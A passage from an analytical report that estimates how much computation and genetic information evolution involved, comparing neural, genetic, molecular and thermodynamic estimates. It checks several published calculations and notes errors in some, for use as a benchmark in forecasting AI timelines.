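2. The bound is 2 × 10^4 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.
3. Over a million generations, that comes to 6 × 10^8 bits, or 7.5 × 10^7 bytes.

This is 10% of the genome's capacity in about 20 million years. They doubt that evolution achieved this, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have undone earlier gains.

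Estimates of how much new design went into the human brain depend on the choice of limit. Worden assumes that about a tenth of a bit per generation went into brain design, which gives 10 million bits since the Cambrian. The human brain has been growing rapidly for about 2 million years, or 100,000 generations of 20 years. (Worden gives 10,000 generations, which looks like a slip.) At Worden's rate, this period added only about 10,000 bits, and he concludes that human brains are mostly enlarged versions of other primates' brains, with very little new design. The general bound of 600 bits per generation would allow 6 × 10^7 bits over the same period, six times Worden's total for all brain evolution. Worden's conclusion may well be right, but it does not follow from the general bound.

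### Keeping information against mutation

Selection also has to preserve the information already in the genome. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate how much information it could preserve in a mammal's genome. Copying errors change about one base in 10^8 per generation, and each harmful error eventually causes one death. If selection removes about half of each generation, it can protect at most about 10^8 bases, or 25 million bytes.

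Yudkowsky's own simulation did not confirm this result. Another participant, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might allow the whole genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky then advised readers not to cite the 25-million-byte figure.

Later theory helps to explain the failure. For a mutation rate μ, Hledík and colleagues find that strong selection maintains about ln 2 / μ bits per unit of C. With μ at 10^−8, that is 7 × 10^7 bits, close to Yudkowsky's limit. Weak selection on genes that sex reshuffles can maintain about

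N / [μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits per unit of C

When Nμ is large, this is close to 1 / (4μ²), the same inverse-square pattern Dai found. For a population of 10^4 and the human mutation rate, it gives 10^12 bits, far more than the genome can hold. Linked genes and genes that depend on each other would lower the figure, but mutation alone does not impose a limit of 25 million bytes.

### How much the human genome contains

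The estimates all fall well below the genome's capacity:

| Estimate | Bits | Bytes | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the human genome | 6 × 10^9 | 7.5 × 10^8 | 100% |
| Hledík and colleagues' example, a million generations | 6 × 10^8 | 7.5 × 10^7 | 10% |
| Bases under selection, from Peck and Waxman | 4 × 10^8 | 4.9 × 10^7 | 7% |
| Yudkowsky's withdrawn limit | 2 × 10^8 | 2.5 × 10^7 | 3% |
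| Kimura, since the Cambrian | 10^8 | 1.3 × 10^7 | 2% |
| Worden, brain design only | 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^6 | 0.2% |

Peck and Waxman give the figure in the third row to reject the method behind it, although that method seems the most direct. It counts the bases under purifying selection, where small changes usually reduce fitness, and these make up at least 7% of the human genome. In their model, the effect of every base depends on all the others. A random genome of 5 million bases evolves until no single change can improve it, which takes only about 17 beneficial mutations. Changing any base is then harmful, so counting the bases under selection, at two bits each, gives 10 million bits, although nearly all of the sequence is still random.

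The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar point in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He imagined a program that grows from random bits, with a programmer who can correct only a limited number of them. Nearly every bit in the finished program might still have a function, because the programmer would have chosen corrections that work with the random bits.

Counting selected bases can also miss information. Hledík and colleagues point out that many weakly selected bases could together store a great deal, even if geneticists cannot detect selection on any one of them.

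### Three changes that separate the measures

Suppose that every animal had lived twice as long and taken twice as long to breed, with the same number alive at any time. Total neural computation would have been the same, but only half as many animals would have been born, in half as many generations. For example, if nematodes had lived for two months instead of one, 2 × 10^30 of them would have lived instead of 4 × 10^30, but they would still have performed 2.7 × 10^41 FLOP in total.

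Now suppose instead that every brain had twice as many synapses. The computation would double, with no more tests or rounds than before. Doubling the population has a third pattern of effects:

| Change | Neural FLOP | Animals born | Generations | Kimura's and Worden's limits on total information | Hledík and colleagues' limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives twice as long | Same | Half | Half | Half | Half |
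| Brains twice as large | Double | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Populations twice as large | Double | Double | Same | Same | Double |

The table holds the strength of selection per generation constant. But a longer life might test an animal's abilities more reliably, because one piece of bad luck would matter less, and a larger brain might allow evolution to find behaviours that a smaller one could not produce. The measures count tests and the computation they require, but they don't show how much information selection gains from each test.

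### Choosing a measure

Neural FLOP is the right measure for someone who plans to simulate every brain for its whole life. Neuron-years are useful for the same purpose when the computation per neuron is in dispute.

If a short test of each animal can replace simulating its whole life, the number of animals is a better starting point for the estimate. A population of about 400,000 hominins over 6.7 million years, with an average lifespan of 20 years, comes to 1.3 × 10^11 individuals. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per brain, simulating their entire lives would take 3.4 × 10^34 FLOP. Testing each for one hour would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 175,000 times less.

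The number of generations sets the minimum running time. A large enough computer could test a whole population at once, but it can't start the next generation until the parents have been selected. At one minute per generation, 470 million generations would take about 900 years, however many processors were available.

Genetic information measures the size of what evolution's search found, so it is most relevant to Cotra's genome anchor, which gives a model as many parameters as the genome has bytes. That figure is based on the genome's capacity. If selection has stored only Kimura's 10^8 bits, the same reasoning would give a model 60 times smaller. But the amount of information doesn't determine how much computation it took to find. The combination of a three-digit lock contains about 10 bits, whether a thief guesses it on the first try or tries all thousand possibilities.

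## What a count of neurons leaves out

Life is about 4 billion years old, and cells processed information for billions of years before neurons evolved. Every FLOP total so far starts with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, and leaves out all cells other than neurons.

### Signals before neurons

The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose, a better food, is scarce. One protein blocks the enzymes' genes until lactose removes it, and another switches them on fully when glucose runs low. Together, the two proteins carry out a logical rule with two inputs. All organisms regulate genes in similar ways, and an animal's cells follow long chains of these rules as they turn into skin, muscle or neurons.

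*E. coli* also has a short memory. Chemical changes to its receptors record how much food was around a few seconds earlier. If conditions are improving, it swims straight for longer before turning.

Microbes also exchange chemical signals. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* estimates the worldwide rate of information transfer by multiplying the number of prokaryotes, the number of neighbours each can signal to, the fraction active at any moment, and the information passed between one pair per second.

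Electrical signals don't require neurons. Bacteria in a film can coordinate their feeding by passing waves of potassium ions from cell to cell. When an insect touches a hair on a Venus flytrap, an electrical pulse crosses the leaf, and the trap closes if a second pulse follows within about 20 seconds. Glass sponges stop pumping water when it is full of sediment, using electrical pulses that travel through their tissue.

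Reproduction has something in common with running a program. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas describes how the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could copy itself by following coded instructions, before biologists had worked out how DNA does this.

### Whether engineers would have to repeat it

Cotra conceded that leaving out the precursors of neurons and the DNA of early animals may have made her total too low. This report made a rough calculation for gene regulation in nematodes. It assumes a worm of 1,000 cells with 20,000 genes in each, and a model that updates every gene's activity once a minute at 10 FLOP per gene:

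1. One cell takes 20,000 × 10 / 60 = 3,300 FLOP/s.
2. One worm takes 3.3 × 10^6 FLOP/s, about 170 times the middle estimate for its nervous system.
3. All nematodes over their effective duration of 415 million years take about 4 × 10^43 FLOP.

That is 13 times this report's estimate of 3 × 10^42 FLOP for all animal nervous systems. Under the same model, 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes with 3,000 genes each would take about 3 × 10^50 FLOP over 4 billion years, a hundred million times the neural total.

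A well-designed program could avoid most of this work because *C. elegans* develops in almost the same way every time, cell by cell. The program could calculate one worm's development, store the result and recalculate only what a new mutation changes. Accounting for Cotra's concession could therefore add several orders of magnitude to the estimate or almost nothing, depending on how closely the program has to copy nature.

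Shulman and Bostrom would leave out the cell's energy chemistry, but Baum argues for including the genome's organisation because it gives an evolutionary search a valuable representation. In a genetic algorithm, the representation determines what a mutation can do. If a genome listed every connection in a brain separately, enlarging one region would take millions of coordinated changes. Real genomes contain control genes that direct many others, so a single change can have a large and orderly effect. For example, one mutation in a fruit fly produces a pair of legs in place of the antennae.

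Baum is right that a rerun of evolution needs a good representation. But biologists already know a great deal about how genomes are organised, and engineers could copy the useful parts without repeating the search that found them. The early history of life would matter much more if every representation engineers devised failed.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* makes a more basic objection to counting neurons. When a person learns, neural activity directly changes the brain, so it makes sense to count that activity. But evolution changes DNA, and a neuron's activity affects the DNA of later generations only by helping the animal survive and breed, just as a heartbeat does. On this view, neurons have no special place in evolution, and a full count has to include the heart, the gut and the animal's surroundings.

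The argument is correct about what natural selection acts on, but that does not mean all of these things take equal computation to simulate. In most tests of intelligence, a simple formula that turns food into energy could replace a simulated gut, but replacing the brain with a formula would defeat the purpose of the test.

### Attempts to count all of life

Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, treated life as a large parallel computer with DNA as its storage. They multiplied the number of cells in each group of organisms by the group's average genome size and got a total of 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, plus or minus two thirds of that. Plants hold about two thirds of this DNA, prokaryotes hold most of the rest, and animals hold less than 1%.

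"An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere" counts the transcription of one base as one operation. In transcription, an enzyme called RNA polymerase copies DNA into RNA one letter at a time. The paper estimates that if cells transcribed all their DNA at once, at 30 bases per second, life could perform about 10^39 operations per second. The real rate is probably much lower, because even in actively growing *E. coli* only about a quarter of the genes are in use.

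The figure is too high even as a limit. One polymerase processes 30 bases per second, but the calculation applies that speed to every base, as if each had its own polymerase. A polymerase covers roughly 40 bases, so by this report's calculation, DNA packed with as many polymerases as could fit would support about 4 × 10^37 operations per second. If the average prokaryote has 100 polymerases at work, all prokaryotes together perform about 1.5 × 10^34 operations per second.

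Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, counts a much faster process, the release of energy by protein fibres inside cells. These fibres contain many molecules of the amino acid tryptophan, which can share the energy of one ultraviolet photon and release it together more quickly than a single molecule could. Kurian treats each release as a possible logical operation and puts the maximum at about 10^13 per second for a bundle of fibres in one axon. If every cell with a nucleus has 100 fibres, life on Earth could perform about 10^41 operations per second.

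Kurian then multiplies by the age of the Earth and gets at most 10^60 operations. But 4.5 billion years is 1.4 × 10^17 seconds, so the product is about 10^58. The difference matters because Kurian's argument depends on 10^60 matching the square root of the 10^120 operations that the observable universe could have performed.

Cells also could not sustain 10^41 operations per second. An ultraviolet photon of the kind Kurian describes carries about 7 × 10^−19 joules. If every operation used up one photon, that rate would take 7 × 10^22 watts, roughly 400,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurian's experiments measured how efficiently the fibres re-emit light, which is not evidence that cells use that light to make decisions. *Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (2025) applies the same method to a slime mould, which has no neurons, and is open to the same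 doubt.

Kurian estimates that all animal neurons together perform about 10^25 operations per second, the same rate as Cotra's estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because Kurian's inputs imply only 2 × 10^22 neurons, less than a tenth of Ray's low estimate, but Kurian assigns each neuron 1,000 operations per second instead of Cotra's 33.

Kurian's figures prompted two researchers at MIT to make their own estimate. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, define an operation as a small molecular change with a biological function, usually a chemical bond that forms or breaks. They start from energy:

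1. Photosynthesis captures about 10^14 to 10^15 watts of sunlight.
2. Depending on its type, a bond takes from a few hundredths of an electronvolt to 3 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules).
3. Life therefore makes or breaks about 10^33 to 10^35 bonds per second.
4. Over 4 billion years, that comes to 10^50 to 10^52 operations.

By their count, the brain performs at most a few percent of the operations in a human body. This estimate has a firmer basis than Kurian's, because these reactions certainly happen and the energy for them is known to within about a factor of ten. But most of them build cells or keep them alive, and have no direct connection with behaviour.

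The largest estimate follows from the objection that neurons should not be treated as special. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes simulating atoms instead, at one calculation per atom per second. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and runs the simulation for 10^16 seconds. The post gives the total as 10^70, but Ahuja and Schmidt point out that these factors multiply to 10^60.

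The factor of a million is a guess. It gives 10^44 atoms, which is several hundred times the number in all living things but less than a thousandth of the number in the oceans. One calculation per second is also far too few. Standard simulations of molecules advance in steps of about 10^−15 seconds, so at 100 FLOP per atom per step the total would be 10^77 FLOP. That figure would be useless for planning, and it would apply equally to a planet with no intelligent life.

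Nuño Sempere's objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* concerns only the animals' surroundings. In reply, one commenter calculates that 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, less than half of Cotra's rate for neurons, would provide a high-end graphics card for every 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, though far less than that for each nematode.

### One brain in five units

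These totals can't be compared directly, because each is a count of a different kind of event. Transcribing a base or breaking a bond is not equivalent to performing one FLOP. Even for one brain, the number of operations depends on what is counted. Lloyd and Reilly get a few trillion per second if they count only the information in spikes, 10^15 to 10^18 if they count the firing of neurons or synapses, and 10^19 if they count each molecule of neurotransmitter that a synapse releases.

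The table below, calculated for this report, puts the totals on a rough common scale by dividing each by what one human brain performs per second in the same unit. The last column gives the number of seconds one human brain would need to match each total. The brain's DNA figure uses Landenmark and colleagues' method with 1.7 × 10^11 cells.

| One operation | One human brain, per second | Total over history | Brain-seconds |
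|---|---|---|---|
| A FLOP in a model of nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^15 | 10^41 | 10^26 |
| The same (this report's tally) | 10^15 | 3 × 10^42 | 3 × 10^27 |
| A bond made or broken (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10^19 | 10^50 to 10^52 | 10^31 to 10^33 |
| A base transcribed (Landenmark and colleagues' rate for 4 billion years) | 3 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^56 | 6 × 10^33 |
| A light-driven event (Kurian, corrected) | 10^24 | 10^58 | 10^34 |
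| One FLOP per atom per second | 10^26 | 10^60 | 10^34 |

The totals range over 19 orders of magnitude, but the brain-seconds range over only eight, so more than half of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit. Most of the rest comes from including plants, microbes and an extra three billion years.

The totals in the last four rows are fairly close together because bonds, bases, fibres and atoms are all roughly proportional to the amount of living matter. Landenmark and colleagues put the mass of all life at about 2 × 10^12 tonnes, equal to the mass of 1.4 × 10^15 human brains. Over 4 billion years, that gives 2 × 10^32 brain-seconds, which is within the range for bonds and within about two orders of magnitude of the other three. Counting molecular events is therefore close to multiplying the mass of life by how long it has existed. By these counts, a field of grass scores higher than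 the cow that eats it, so the totals are of little use for estimating how hard it is to find an intelligent mind.

### Sunlight and the price of a bit

Ege Erdil's estimate is based on energy rather than a count of cells or neurons. Nearly all of life's energy comes from the sun, so the sunlight that reaches the Earth limits how much computation evolution could have performed.

Erdil converted the energy into computation with Landauer's principle. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states (0 or 1) become one, and nothing in the machine records which it was. The laws of physics do not allow that information to vanish, so it must pass into the surroundings as heat. The minimum is

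E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.8 × 10^−21 joules. Operations that erase nothing can in principle avoid this cost, but ordinary computers erase bits all the time.

As Ahuja and Schmidt describe the calculation, Erdil started with 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight per year and a temperature of 3 kelvins, about that of outer space. The result is 10^47 bit erasures per year. Erdil then made four deductions:

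| Reason | Orders of magnitude removed |
|---|---|
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real systems use far more energy than Landauer's minimum | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the energy plays no part in evolution | 2 to 3 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, not 3 | 2 |

Together, the deductions remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP per year. Erdil used 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The full range gives 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP over the same period.

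Only the correction for temperature is precise. The allowance for bit erasures looks too small, at least for present computers. A commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* calculates that the transistors in an RTX 4090 graphics card could switch 1.6 × 10^20 times per second. The card performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so each FLOP may involve up to 2 million switches. The allowance for inefficiency is too large for some of the chemistry in cells. Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* reports a 2017 finding by Chris Kempes and colleagues that cells use at most ten times Landauer's minimum energy to add an amino acid to a protein.

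If every reaction in a cell counts as computation, the total could exceed Erdil's figure of 10^45. *Life's Energy and Information* cites an estimate by Gorshkov that life processes 10^35 bits per second, calculated by dividing the energy of photosynthesis by roughly the minimum energy needed per bit. Over a billion years, that would be 3 × 10^51 bits. Erdil's figure is better understood as a generous upper limit on computation that is about as inefficient as a brain's. Erdil defended such a loose limit by arguing that it is easier to justify than a tight one when nobody understands the physical process well.

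Even a firm limit on how much evolution computed would not limit what it would take to simulate evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so a computer simulating evolution might need more energy than the Earth received in sunlight while evolution took place.

### An upper limit that is too low

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a human brain or body because they assumed that a person turns energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth as a whole, where most sunlight only warms the air, land and sea. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body's. They called these limits conservative and suggested that readers who accept the method should lower Cotra's 10^41 FLOP accordingly.

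Both limits are millions of times lower than the method should give. Ahuja and Schmidt's spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, defines the result as the energy in the system divided by the energy per FLOP. No stated deduction explains the difference, and any unstated ones can't be determined.

Ahuja and Schmidt probably multiplied the energy per second by the number of years without converting the years to seconds. They also give an upper figure of 6.19 × 10^46 for Landauer's principle, which at 2.8 × 10^−21 joules per bit takes 1.73 × 10^26 joules. The Earth intercepts 1.73 × 10^17 joules of sunlight per second, and multiplying that by a billion, the number of years, gives the same 1.73 × 10^26.

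The other two results fit the same explanation. A brain that performs 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts would perform 6.1 × 10^40 FLOP with 1.73 × 10^26 joules. Counting the whole body's energy use instead, at 1,500 kilocalories a day or 73 watts, gives 1.7 × 10^40 FLOP. Both totals match the published figures, although the FLOP rate and the calorie figure are inferred from the results.

A year has 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so correcting the mistake would raise the limits to about 2 × 10^48 for the brain and 5 × 10^47 for the body. The published figures are not upper limits and are no reason to lower Cotra's estimate. The corrected limits are valid if nothing on Earth computes more efficiently than a person, but they are weaker than Erdil's 10^45 because they are calculated as if all sunlight powered brains.

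### How much computation food could power

The energy that life captures gives a more useful limit. The roboticist Alan Winfield estimated that photosynthesis has captured 5.7 × 10^30 joules over about three billion years, according to Elektor Magazine's *Is Energy Cost The Limiting Factor To Creating Artificial Intelligence?*. At the human brain's efficiency of 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, that energy would power about 3 × 10^44 FLOP.

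Animals get only part of this energy and spend only part of their share on nervous systems. As a rough guess, suppose that both parts are a tenth:

1. Photosynthesis captures at least 10^14 watts, so nervous systems receive 10^12 watts.
2. At 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, they perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP/s.
3. Over 600 million years, that comes to about 10^42 FLOP.

This report's synapse-based total is about three times higher, and its rate for animals alive today, 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP/s, is about six times higher. Small brains may account for the difference. By the same synapse standard, a fruit fly's brain performs 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s on 1.2 microwatts, nearly seven times as many FLOP per joule as a human brain.

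Energy is also a reason to distrust totals based on the same amount of computation for every neuron. At 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, the animals alive today would perform 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP/s. At the human brain's efficiency, their nervous systems would need 1.2 × 10^14 watts, more than the low estimate for all the energy that photosynthesis captures. Even if small brains were seven times as efficient, nervous systems would use about a sixth of that energy, leaving much less for the rest of the animals' bodies and for the microbes and fungi that consume most of what plants produce.
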